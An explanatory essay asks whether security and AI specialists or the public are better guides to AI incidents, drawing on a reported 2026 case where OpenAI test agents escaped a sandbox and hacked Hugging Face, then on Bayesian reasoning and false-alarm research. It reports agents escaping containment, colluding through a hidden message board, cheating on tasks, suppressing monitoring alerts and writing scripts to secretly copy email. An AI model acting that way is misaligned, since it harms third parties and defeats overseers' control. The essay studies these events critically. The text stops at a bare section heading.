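# Whether Specialists in Computer Security and AI Are Better Guides Than the Public to AI Incidents

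## The Hugging Face intrusion and the dispute over how to react

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operators authorised. People who work on computer security or AI often react to such events differently from everyone else, and they differ among themselves. Alarm here means a stated judgement that an event shows a serious danger and calls for action. Calm means the absence of alarm. A calm person may have weighed the event and found it minor, or may never have heard of it, and the two look the same from outside. If specialists are alarmed and most other people are not, an ordinary reader has to decide which reaction is better evidence of danger, and how much better.

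People asked versions of this question about laboratory biology, engineering and computer networks long before they asked it about AI. It became pressing in 2026 mostly because of an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's systems without any human telling them to.

### What happened in July

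OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tests how well its models can attack computer systems so that it can decide what protections a release needs. In July it used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI gave the tasks to agents, which are models that use a computer to carry out long jobs without a person guiding each step. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep a model's actions from reaching the outside world. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards, the training and filters that normally stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do.

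On 8 July the agents reached the public internet through a vulnerability that the software's maker did not know about. OpenAI had set them up to work separately, but they had found a place to leave one another messages. They looked for material about the test, and Hugging Face was a likely place to find it. Between 11 and 13 July, by the dates in OpenAI's technical report, they broke into parts of the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service.

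*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter summary, reports that most of the agents already had the answer to their task because they had cheated. Their written reasoning shows that they carried on because they expected the scoring program to reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of that program did not check how an answer was obtained, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

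The reported damage at Hugging Face was limited. The agents ran code on 41 of its servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed. She also quoted a Hugging Face employee who noticed that every destructive command the agents sent to cloud services ran in a mode that only simulates the result. The agents could probably have done much more harm, and people already disagree about whether that is reassuring.

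Hugging Face noticed the intruders first. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from end to end. It did not know whose model the system used. It had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. A security alert on 19 July set off an internal investigation, staff made the connection on 20 July, and the company publicly admitted it on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, inferred from a later OpenAI talk that staff made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research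 cluster on it.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" but did not mention agents communicating with one another. That came out on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference (Fortune, 2026). So anyone who reacted in July, specialist or not, did so without knowing a fact that became central to the later accounts.

Those later accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of AI systems, published a 91-page report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

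The investigation's independence had limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the three investigators could examine, and it could redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They had six days on the premises and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their scope excluded what happened in training before the test and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. Theirs is the most detailed outside account of the agents' behaviour, but it mostly covers one week.

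### Other incidents, and what followed

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the intrusion remains the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has found from its own models. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), an article on a trade news site, counts five cases in July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta left a test environment and reached the systems of real organisations. It also cites a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes an earlier test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos came across an answer key, while a tool for reading the model's internal states detected plans to conceal what it had done. In November, IBTimes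 UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported an allegation by California's lawyers that OpenAI models had accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped again and reached an outside chatbot. According to California, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. In early October OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On 18 November it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant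 loss of control’*.

One October case involved no large AI company. An AI hacking tool that a lone security researcher was testing took customer names, email addresses, phone numbers and parts of sales and support conversations from WorkOS, an American technology firm. The researcher came forward and said that it was an accident and that he had deleted the data. The firm and an outside investigator confirmed that his tool was responsible. Nobody has published how it left the test environment. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the tool got in through an old internal application that was reachable from the internet and accepted an easily guessed identifier.

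California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its testing is a public nuisance and that its statements about safety misled people. According to the complaint, OpenAI had made 27 losses of control public but had told investigators of more than 80, a difference that matters for judging how common these events are. IBTimes UK rightly warned that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

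### Who counts as a specialist

For this question, a specialist is someone with professional knowledge of computer security or of what AI systems can do. The public is everyone else, including well-educated people and experts in other fields, such as surgeons and judges.

The two kinds of specialist know different things. A security engineer knows how intrusions normally go, which flaws are common, how a network should contain a misbehaving program, and how serious it is when an intruder holds a given set of credentials. For the Hugging Face intrusion, a security engineer can tell how much of it a competent human attacker could have done and which ordinary precautions were missing. Someone who studies AI capabilities knows what models could do six months ago, how training shapes their behaviour, and whether a strange action is a one-off or something researchers have seen grow from one model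 to the next, but may not know whether the network was well built. OpenAI's technical report has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as their makers intend.

OpenAI wrote in September that it had at first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, but had since come to see it as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summarized the August report as finding a failure of alignment as much as of security. People outside the company still weighted the two differently. IANS, a security research firm, titled its bulletin *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). A few days later, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent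 similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both views could be right, since the first is about how this intrusion got so far and the second is about future incidents.

Specialists can also react too calmly to an incident, as they did at OpenAI, and the kind of expertise they have can matter a great deal. In late May a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, saw that the agents were using a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July the security team removed credentials, closed some routes and rebuilt the affected system. The tests started again on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI has since said that the leaders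 of the response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered.

The public is not uniformly calm either. Bonta, a lawyer, is plainly alarmed, though CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him setting aside "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blaming a predictable failure of company culture instead. Alarmed laypeople, like calm ones, can get basic facts wrong. Fifteen states had demanded answers from OpenAI in August, and one of their press releases, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes OpenAI as "releasing" an experimental model in July. The model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

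### Three answers

One answer is that a calm public should believe the alarmed specialists. This is deference, which means adopting another person's judgement because of who they are, without assessing their reasons. Its defenders point out that specialists have read the reports and know what was normal a year ago, while most people haven't read them, don't know this, and never will. One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the intrusion a major warning shot and possibly the last one. On this view, readers who cannot check that judgement should still take the intrusion more seriously because of it.

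Others would give the alarm less weight, for reasons that are not all compatible. People who have predicted rogue AI for years may be biased towards seeing it. A company that sells AI models may gain from publicity about how capable they are. *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, SAN's news report on OpenAI's admission, raises that suspicion in its title. Or the alarmed may be sincere but reading too much into an engineering failure, in which a company built a leaky test environment, missed its own alerts and reacted late. If so, the public's calm could be closer to the truth, even though much of the public never looked into the incident.

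The third answer is to judge each claim separately instead of trusting either group as a whole. "The agents attacked Hugging Face without human direction", "better security would have stopped them" and the forecast that "something like this will happen again, and worse" are three different claims. A specialist might deserve nearly full trust on one of them and hardly more than a member of the public on another, and a security engineer and an AI researcher might deserve that trust on different claims.

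## How much an alarm or its absence should change a belief

A reader who judges each claim separately still has to decide how much a specialist's alarm about that claim should count, and how much other people's calm should count against it. Probability theory gives an exact answer if the necessary numbers are available. The reader starts with the belief they held before anyone reacted, then adjusts it according to how likely the reaction would be if the danger were real, compared with how likely it would be if the danger weren't.

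The rule goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century British cleric, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, new evidence multiplies the odds by a single number, the likelihood ratio:

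odds after the reaction = odds before the reaction × likelihood ratio

An alarm's likelihood ratio is the probability of the alarm if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger isn't real. Similarly, if a medical test comes back positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 30% of people who don't, a positive result triples the odds that the patient is ill. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

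### A worked example

In this invented example, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI incident shows a serious wider danger. Specialists raise an alarm in 90% of serious cases and 30% of the others, so an alarm is three times as likely in a serious case. If they raise one, the reader's odds should rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance.

In the example, specialists catch nine serious cases out of ten, but only one in four of their alarms concerns a serious danger. This is because most incidents are not serious. Out of 1,000 incidents, 100 are serious, and specialists raise an alarm about 90 of them. They also raise an alarm about 270 of the other 900, so 90 of their 360 alarms concern a serious danger.

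The public stays calm in 80% of serious cases and in 95% of the others. The ratio is 0.84, so public calm on its own lowers the belief from 10% to 8.6%. A reader who learns that the specialists are alarmed and the public is calm multiplies the odds by both ratios and ends up at about 22%, three points lower than if the reader had known only about the specialists' alarm.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two reactions are independent among serious incidents and also among the others, so that within each group, knowing how specialists reacted doesn't help predict how the public reacted. This is rarely quite true, because the public hears about specialists' alarm in the news.

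The table adds the opposite reactions, and also a habitual worrier, who is alarmed by nearly everything.

| Reaction | Probability if serious | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists alarmed | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Specialists calm | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 1.6% |
| Public alarmed | 20% | 5% | 4 | 31% |
| Public calm | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 8.6% |
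| Worrier alarmed | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| Worrier calm | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 5.3% |

The strongest evidence in the table is the specialists' calm, which all but rules out a serious danger.

### When calm is evidence of safety

Evidence supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the weak likelihood principle. So calm is evidence of safety only if a real danger would have alarmed people, just as a silent smoke detector is reassuring only if its battery works.

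In the example, the public would have stayed calm in 80% of serious cases, so its calm is only weak evidence that an incident is not serious. If it would have stayed calm in 95% of both serious and non-serious cases, its calm would be no evidence at all, however many people were calm. The same is true of the calm of people who have never heard of the incident, and surveys can measure how many such people there are.

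Specialists' calm is evidence of safety only if a serious problem would have made them less likely to stay calm. The leaders of OpenAI's response to the June alert did not know about the agents' message board, so they would probably have stayed calm whether or not its messages pointed to something serious. Their calm was therefore poor evidence of safety, even though they had professional knowledge and were responding to the right incident.

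A very common reaction also can't change a belief much. The belief a reader starts with must equal the average of the beliefs she might end up with, weighted by how often each reaction happens. In the example, the public is calm about 93.5% of incidents, so its calm can lower her belief only slightly, while its rare alarm raises it from 10% to 31%.

A habitual worrier's calm is much better evidence than his alarm. He is alarmed in 95% of serious cases and 90% of the others. If the probability that a case is serious starts at 10%, his alarm raises it only to 10.5%, while his calm lowers it from 10% to 5.3%. Somebody who has predicted disaster after every new AI model is roughly in this position. His latest prediction may still be right, but readers would have heard it either way, so they have to look elsewhere for evidence.

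### Ability and readiness

The public's alarm has a higher likelihood ratio in the table than the specialists' alarm, although the specialists in the example are much better at telling serious incidents from others. This is because the specialists are also much readier to raise an alarm, and the ratio depends on both that readiness and the ability to tell incidents apart.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates an observer's ability to recognize serious incidents from their readiness to raise an alarm. In this theory, every incident gives the observer some impression of danger. Serious incidents make a stronger impression on average than other incidents, though the two ranges overlap a lot. The observer raises an alarm when the impression passes a threshold. Ability is the distance between the average impressions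 from serious and other incidents. Readiness depends on where the observer sets the threshold.

If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, two percentages are enough to work out the ability, which the theory writes as d′:

d′ = z(share of serious incidents that cause alarm) − z(share of other incidents that cause alarm)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The specialists in the example have an ability of 1.8, the public 0.8 and the worrier 0.4. The public's alarm is strong evidence only because the public sets its bar so high that few harmless incidents pass it. If the specialists raised their bar until only 5% of harmless incidents alarmed them, their alarm would have a ratio of about 11 and would move a belief from 10% to 56%. But they would then catch only a little over half of the serious incidents, down from nine in ten.

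A specialist can make each of her warnings stronger evidence of danger just by warning less often, without learning anything. A long list of false alarms, meaning warnings of dangers that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted, shows that she warns readily, not that she is ignorant. To judge her ability, a critic also needs to know her misses, meaning the serious harms she failed to warn of or called negligible.

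Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, assessed the ability and readiness of computer forecasts of volcanic eruptions separately. They scored each model's ability to tell the run-up to an eruption from a quiet period, then looked for the alert level that would have saved the most money and lives. Models with higher ability scores were not always more useful. At Bezymianny, a Russian volcano, a model that scored 0.69 would have been slightly more useful than one that scored 0.76. The record there contained only five eruptions, so the difference may be luck, but it is still a reason not to rank forecasters by ability alone.

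Observers tend to decide when to raise an alarm based on what they themselves stand to lose. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* models animals that listen to the alarm calls of other species. The caller decides whether to flee and call according to its own predators and what it would lose by fleeing, so a listener with different predators has to work with alarms suited to the caller's dangers. People are in much the same position when they listen to a company's staff. OpenAI would have borne the burden of stopping its tests in June, but much of the harm from continuing them fell on Hugging Face.

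### Many alarms from one source

If one alarmed specialist triples the odds that a belief is true, ten should multiply them by 3^10, or about 59,000, but only if they reached their judgements independently. In that case, a reader who started at 10% would end up more than 99.9% sure.

*Given that the first specialist is already alarmed*, the correct ratio for a second is the probability that she is alarmed by a serious incident divided by the probability that she is alarmed by any other. Suppose she repeats the first specialist's view 80% of the time and judges for herself the other 20%. Once the first is alarmed, she will be alarmed in 98% of serious cases and 86% of the others, a ratio of 1.14. Her alarm raises the belief that the incident is serious from 25% to 27.5%, while an independent colleague's would have raised it to 50%. Nine such followers add about as much as one independent specialist,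 and followers who always copied would add nothing.

Someone who repeats another person's alarm adds evidence if she would have refused to repeat a false one. An engineer who agrees after reading the technical report and checking the sequence of events provides stronger evidence than one who only shares the headline.

Reactions to the Hugging Face intrusion in July depended heavily on two short texts, Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's statement. Alarmed posts about those texts were not separate observations of the intrusion, however many there were. Nobody who relied on the texts could have filled in what they left out, including the agents' messages to one another. The August reports by OpenAI and the outside investigators are also less independent than they look, because OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine. Hugging Face's evidence of a break-in did not come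 from OpenAI, since Hugging Face had noticed the intruders on its own systems before it knew whose agents they were.

Calm works the same way. If thirty members of the public were calm independently, each with the ratio of 0.84, their calm would lower a 10% belief to less than 0.1%. That drop is absurd when all thirty are calm because they never heard the story, so the example treats the whole public as one source.

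Readers can also go wrong when they hear only from alarmed specialists. If 20 specialists judge independently and each is alarmed by 30% of harmless incidents, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will be alarmed by any given harmless incident, so a journalist looking for an alarmed expert will almost always find one. Hearing that an expert is alarmed is then almost worthless as evidence, and a reader would do better to ask what share of the specialists who looked at the incident were alarmed.

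### Believing and acting

Someone who puts the probability of serious danger at 22% or 25% still thinks there is probably none, but it may be sensible to act anyway. If a precaution would avert a harm 20 times as great as the burden of taking it, it is worth taking whenever the probability of danger is above 1/20, or 5%, because the expected harm from doing nothing is then greater than the burden.

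Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, used this reasoning to explain why evolution has left people with so much needless anxiety, pain and coughing. His example is a noise that could be a lion. Running away burns 100 calories and being attacked does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of the responses will be false alarms but still normal. The 99% applies only to noises that just justify running. Louder noises would be lions more often, so the overall share of false alarms would be lower. But he is right that most alarms can be false without anyone having made a mistake.

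In the worked example, the 10% belief is above the 5% threshold before anybody reacts, so the precaution is already worth taking. Neither the specialists' alarm nor the public's calm changes that. Only calm specialists would lower the belief enough to make the precaution a waste. If a more expensive precaution costs 4 to avert the same loss of 20, the threshold is 20%. The specialists' alarm then justifies the precaution, because it raises the belief past 20% even after the reader has allowed for the public's calm. The worrier's alarm leaves it well below 20%. In practice, a reaction matters when it moves the belief across the threshold for a particular decision, and people who agree on the probability can still disagree about what the precaution costs.

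Mount Ontake, a volcano in Japan, erupted in 2014 and killed 63 people. Ardid and colleagues ran a forecasting model on records from before the eruption and found that acting on its alerts could have cut the losses by about 90%, with 40 false alarms. Each false alarm would have meant closing hiking trails, which costs little. But the estimate is retrospective, and it assumes that the authorities would have acted on every alert and that closing the mountain would have kept everyone off it.

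They also found that a sensible warning system can look like a failure for years. At Ruapehu, a New Zealand volcano with ski fields on its slopes, precautions would have cost more than doing nothing over the period they studied, because no deadly eruption occurred. Similarly, someone may repeatedly warn about a danger that justifies action even at a 5% chance. If each warning has exactly a 5% chance of being right, twenty in a row will all be false 36% of the time. A person with no ability would also produce twenty false alarms in a row, so the run can't settle whether the person giving the warnings is skilled.

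### Nobody knows the ratios

The most obvious objection is that the percentages are made up. Nobody has a list of 1,000 AI incidents that records which ones showed a serious wider danger and how specialists reacted to each. Even volcanologists, who can tell whether a volcano has erupted, often have only five or six eruptions to work with. Ardid and colleagues warn that estimates of false alarms and misses are inherently uncertain with so few eruptions.

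People don't agree on the starting belief either. After an alarm with a ratio of 3, someone who began at 1% should end up at about 3%, and someone who began at 50% should end up at 75%. They still disagree, though both have responded correctly to the same specialist. Using the rule, they can at least see that they are arguing about what they believed before the incident, and that more quotations from alarmed specialists may not help.

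Rough numbers can be enough for a decision. If the specialists' ratio is between 1.5 and 6, their alarm raises a 10% belief to between 14% and 40%. The cheap precaution is worth taking at either end of that range. The more expensive one, with its 20% threshold, is worth taking only if the ratio is above 2.25, and that is easier to argue about than the ratio's exact value. Ardid and colleagues similarly advise the agencies that issue eruption warnings to start with an alert level that does reasonably well under many different assumptions and adjust it as results come in.

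It also helps to consider what else could have produced the alarm. The central idea of this approach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, is that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. OpenAI called the July intrusion unprecedented, but it might have done so because dramatic language makes a company's models look powerful. If OpenAI would have used the word whether or not it was accurate, its use is not evidence that the intrusion was unprecedented. A desire for publicity is a much worse explanation for OpenAI's admission that staff had looked into an alert in June and let the tests continue.

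### The cost of repeated false alarms

False alarms may lead people to stop listening to later ones, which researchers call warning fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. The smoke detector principle leaves this out, since it assumes that one alarm does not change how people respond to the next. If the effect is strong, the harm from false alarms is greater than the burden of the precautions they set off.

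The calculation can also include damage to future trust. If the precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, and each false alarm does 1 unit of damage to trust, the threshold for raising the alarm rises from 5% to about 9.5%. If each miss also does 5 units of damage to trust, the threshold falls to 7.7%. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, a modelling study of flood warnings, likewise found that the best threshold must balance false alarms against missed floods when public trust depends on the system's recent record.

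The strength of the effect in real life is much less clear. Most of the evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of severe weather in their county. Each extra percentage point in a county's false alarm rate went with about 2% lower odds of taking protective action. The researchers believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link, and they urged significant caution about it. About 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and the true local rate did not predict those ratings once other factors were taken into account. It is hard to see how false alarms would make people lose trust if they haven't noticed them.

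Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual local rate of false alarms did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People who *believed* that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, and after a false alarm people mainly reported relief and gratitude. These are self-reports, and nearly nine in ten warnings in the counties studied were false on average, so the study mostly compared places with many false alarms to places with even more. By contrast, Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* examined tornadoes from 1986 onwards and, as Lim and colleagues summarise it, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after allowing for the strength of the tornado and the length of the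 warning.

Areas differ in many ways besides their false alarms, and an experiment can get around this. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) had 2,000 British residents play a game of ten seasons in which they could pay to protect themselves against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, one group received forecasts prone to false alarms and another received accurate ones. In the tenth, everyone received accurate forecasts. After a warning, the group used to false alarms offered an average of 305 points for protection, compared with 330 in the group used to accurate forecasts, so there was a cry-wolf effect, but it was small. Across all the groups, people who received a warning offered about 150 points more than people who did not, so warnings kept most of their effect even after false alarms.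 The stakes were small, a bonus of at most £5.

The effect may be worse where alarms are loud, frequent and disruptive. Nautilus reported that a siren in the town of Carnation had gone off falsely so many times that one resident said she would now wait and check before leaving. Professionals are affected too. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on hospital monitors, found mostly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts, and staff in some hospitals had deliberately switched alarms off.

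All of this research concerns dangers whose outcome is known quickly, such as tornadoes, which either arrive within the hour or don't. A claim that an AI incident shows a serious wider danger might take years to prove right or wrong, and people may count it as a false alarm merely because nothing has happened yet. A warning that leads a company to fix its systems can also look like a false alarm. The public seems able to make some allowance for such cases. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given.

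That distinction gives specialists some room to warn often without losing people's trust, if they explain their warnings. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism and build trust. Stating a probability likely helps too. In the experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, the forecast probability affected people's choices more than the forecaster's record of false alarms did. A specialist who says an incident has a 10% chance of showing a serious danger, and explains why 10% is enough to act on, has told people in advance that such warnings will usually be false alarms.

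## Which questions about an incident specialists can answer

A likelihood ratio belongs to a particular claim, and people who call an AI incident alarming or minor are usually making several claims at once. "How worrying is this incident?" contains at least five questions:

1. What happened technically?
2. How hard was it to do?
3. Why did the system do it, and will something similar happen again?
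4. What does it imply for society beyond the organisations involved?
5. How bad is that, and what should anyone do about it?

A specialist who deserves trust on one of these five questions can easily be trusted on all of them, because listeners hear a single verdict from a qualified person.

### Who knows what about the Hugging Face intrusion

Security specialists, particularly those who reconstruct break-ins from server logs, are the right people to ask what happened, but they need the logs as well as their training. In July, a security engineer who had read only the two companies' statements knew few facts that a careful lay reader didn't. Her training mostly helped her see what the statements left out. AI researchers also had to explain part of what happened, since much of it was recorded in the agents' messages to one another.

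The security engineer and the AI researcher may give different answers about how hard the intrusion was, because the engineer compares it with attacks by humans and the researcher compares it with what earlier models did. An attack that a competent human would find routine could still be a large advance for a model.

AI researchers know most about why the agents acted as they did, but their evidence is weaker than a server log, because a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour. Whether something similar happens again also depends partly on how well companies build their test environments, which security engineers understand better than AI researchers do, and partly on whether managers stop a test when something looks wrong, which is outside both fields.

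Neither kind of specialist has much special knowledge of an incident's wider implications. In his August essay *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, mentions that the security expert Bruce Schneier wondered what international crisis would have followed if a Chinese model had broken into Hugging Face. The technical facts could have been identical. Predicting the consequences would require knowledge of diplomacy, and for other incidents it might require knowledge of hospitals, insurance or electricity grids.

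How bad the intrusion was and what to do about it are partly questions of values. Specialists can say whether a proposed precaution would work and what it would cost, but they can't determine from their training how much risk other people should have to accept.

### Relying on people one cannot check

Most readers can't verify the answers to the technical questions, but Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that they can still rationally believe the experts. A layperson may be unable to carry out the inquiry, or even to understand the expert's evidence, and still have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig also thought that someone who acknowledges another person as an expert can't rationally refuse to defer to them, and that people who tried to work everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. In his view, a patient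 with conflicting medical opinions shouldn't make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on the illness.

Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. But he insisted that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. It is hard to tell whether every claim about the Hugging Face intrusion meets that condition, because the outside investigators left much of the reading to AI agents. For some claims, a reader should want to know whether a person also checked the transcript.

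Hardwig's argument is strongest for questions about what happened technically. He claimed that experts are less likely to be wrong where sustained inquiry is necessary and effective for finding the answer. Forensic work on a server fits that description. It is much less clear that years of studying AI make someone good at predicting its effects on society. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi goes further and doubts that experts' judgements under uncertainty are significantly more accurate than novices'.

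Hardwig allowed laypeople to reject an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument. He also conceded that when experts disagree and a layperson can't rank them, the layperson must suspend judgement or admit to choosing on some non-rational basis. For the Hugging Face intrusion, a layperson would therefore defer to specialists about the break-in but suspend judgement about whether better security will prevent the next one.

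Hardwig also denied that trusting an expert gives a layperson evidence for the expert's claim. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that people have to depend on experts but rejects this part of Hardwig's argument. Anyone who uses likelihood ratios to learn from a specialist's alarm has to agree with Almassi.

### Choosing between specialists

Martin judged the July and August incidents calmly, but one of the three outside investigators called the Hugging Face intrusion a major warning shot. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence that might help.

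A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but she can see when one expert answers the other's points and gets no answer back. Goldman considered this a reasonable but inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more. He trusted quick, smooth delivery much less, because coached witnesses have it too.

Martin argued for calm because the incidents happened in highly artificial tests with the normal safety features removed. The psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten had already listed the reduced safeguards and a possibly botched test environment as mitigating factors in July, but he argued that they didn't settle the matter. People who worry about misalignment had long expected an AI to do what it was told in a way nobody wanted, and he thought training agents to succeed at tasks would give them goals of this kind. Martin, whose main subject was how to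 run tests safely, didn't discuss that argument. On why the agents did it, the psychiatrist did better by Goldman's test than the security specialist, although this doesn't prove him right.

Goldman warned against judging a claim only by how many experts agree with it, because copied opinions add no evidence. A small group whose members think independently can outweigh a larger one. For an AI incident, agreement between a security engineer and an AI researcher is probably worth more than agreement between two AI researchers who have spent years reading the same authors.

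Appraisals by other experts include formal credentials and reputation among specialists. Formal credentials are not much help with AI agents. A degree in computer science shows that someone has learned the field's established methods, but most people with one earned it before AI agents existed. Reputation is more informative but still fallible. Martin calls the UK government's AI Security Institute the world's foremost independent body for testing the security of advanced AI, but he was writing because an agent in one of its own tests had broken into GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

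Specialists' interests may bias their judgement. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies' commercial interests raise similar doubts about their warnings. Goldman thought a bias across a whole field was harder for novices to detect, because the other experts they might consult would share it. AI safety researchers may overstate a danger that their funding depends on, and security specialists may resent a new topic that draws attention from their older concerns. Martin complains openly about the attention the AI incidents received, and thinks a suspected Iranian attack on the water supply in Minnesota deserved much more.

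Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all. A novice today can't check an astronomer's claim that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone who is there that day can. Similarly, laypeople could check July's guesses about the intrusion once the August reports came out, though forecasts about society could take decades to check. Security specialists have a long record of warnings that laypeople can examine, whereas specialists in AI agents have had only a few years to build one.

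Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher, was more optimistic than Goldman about laypeople's ability to judge specialists. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that people with an ordinary education and access to the web can work out whom to trust about climate change. They can look at a person's training and honesty, whether the person responds to criticism, and whether the specialists have reached a consensus.

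Climate science is an easier case than an AI incident because it has decades of peer-reviewed research and institutions that publish statements of what the field agrees on. Much of the public evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion came from OpenAI within a few weeks, so a consensus had no time to form. Anderson's point about criticism applies much better to AI incidents. Everyone who commented in July had a chance to reconsider in August, after the agents' message board became public. Commentators who kept repeating their July opinions without addressing the message board gave readers a reason to trust them less, whether they were alarmed or calm.

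These methods only help people willing to use them. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, an article on how people judge matters outside their competence, Ballantyne and Dunning report that dismissiveness towards scientists was found overwhelmingly among people who lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method.

### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

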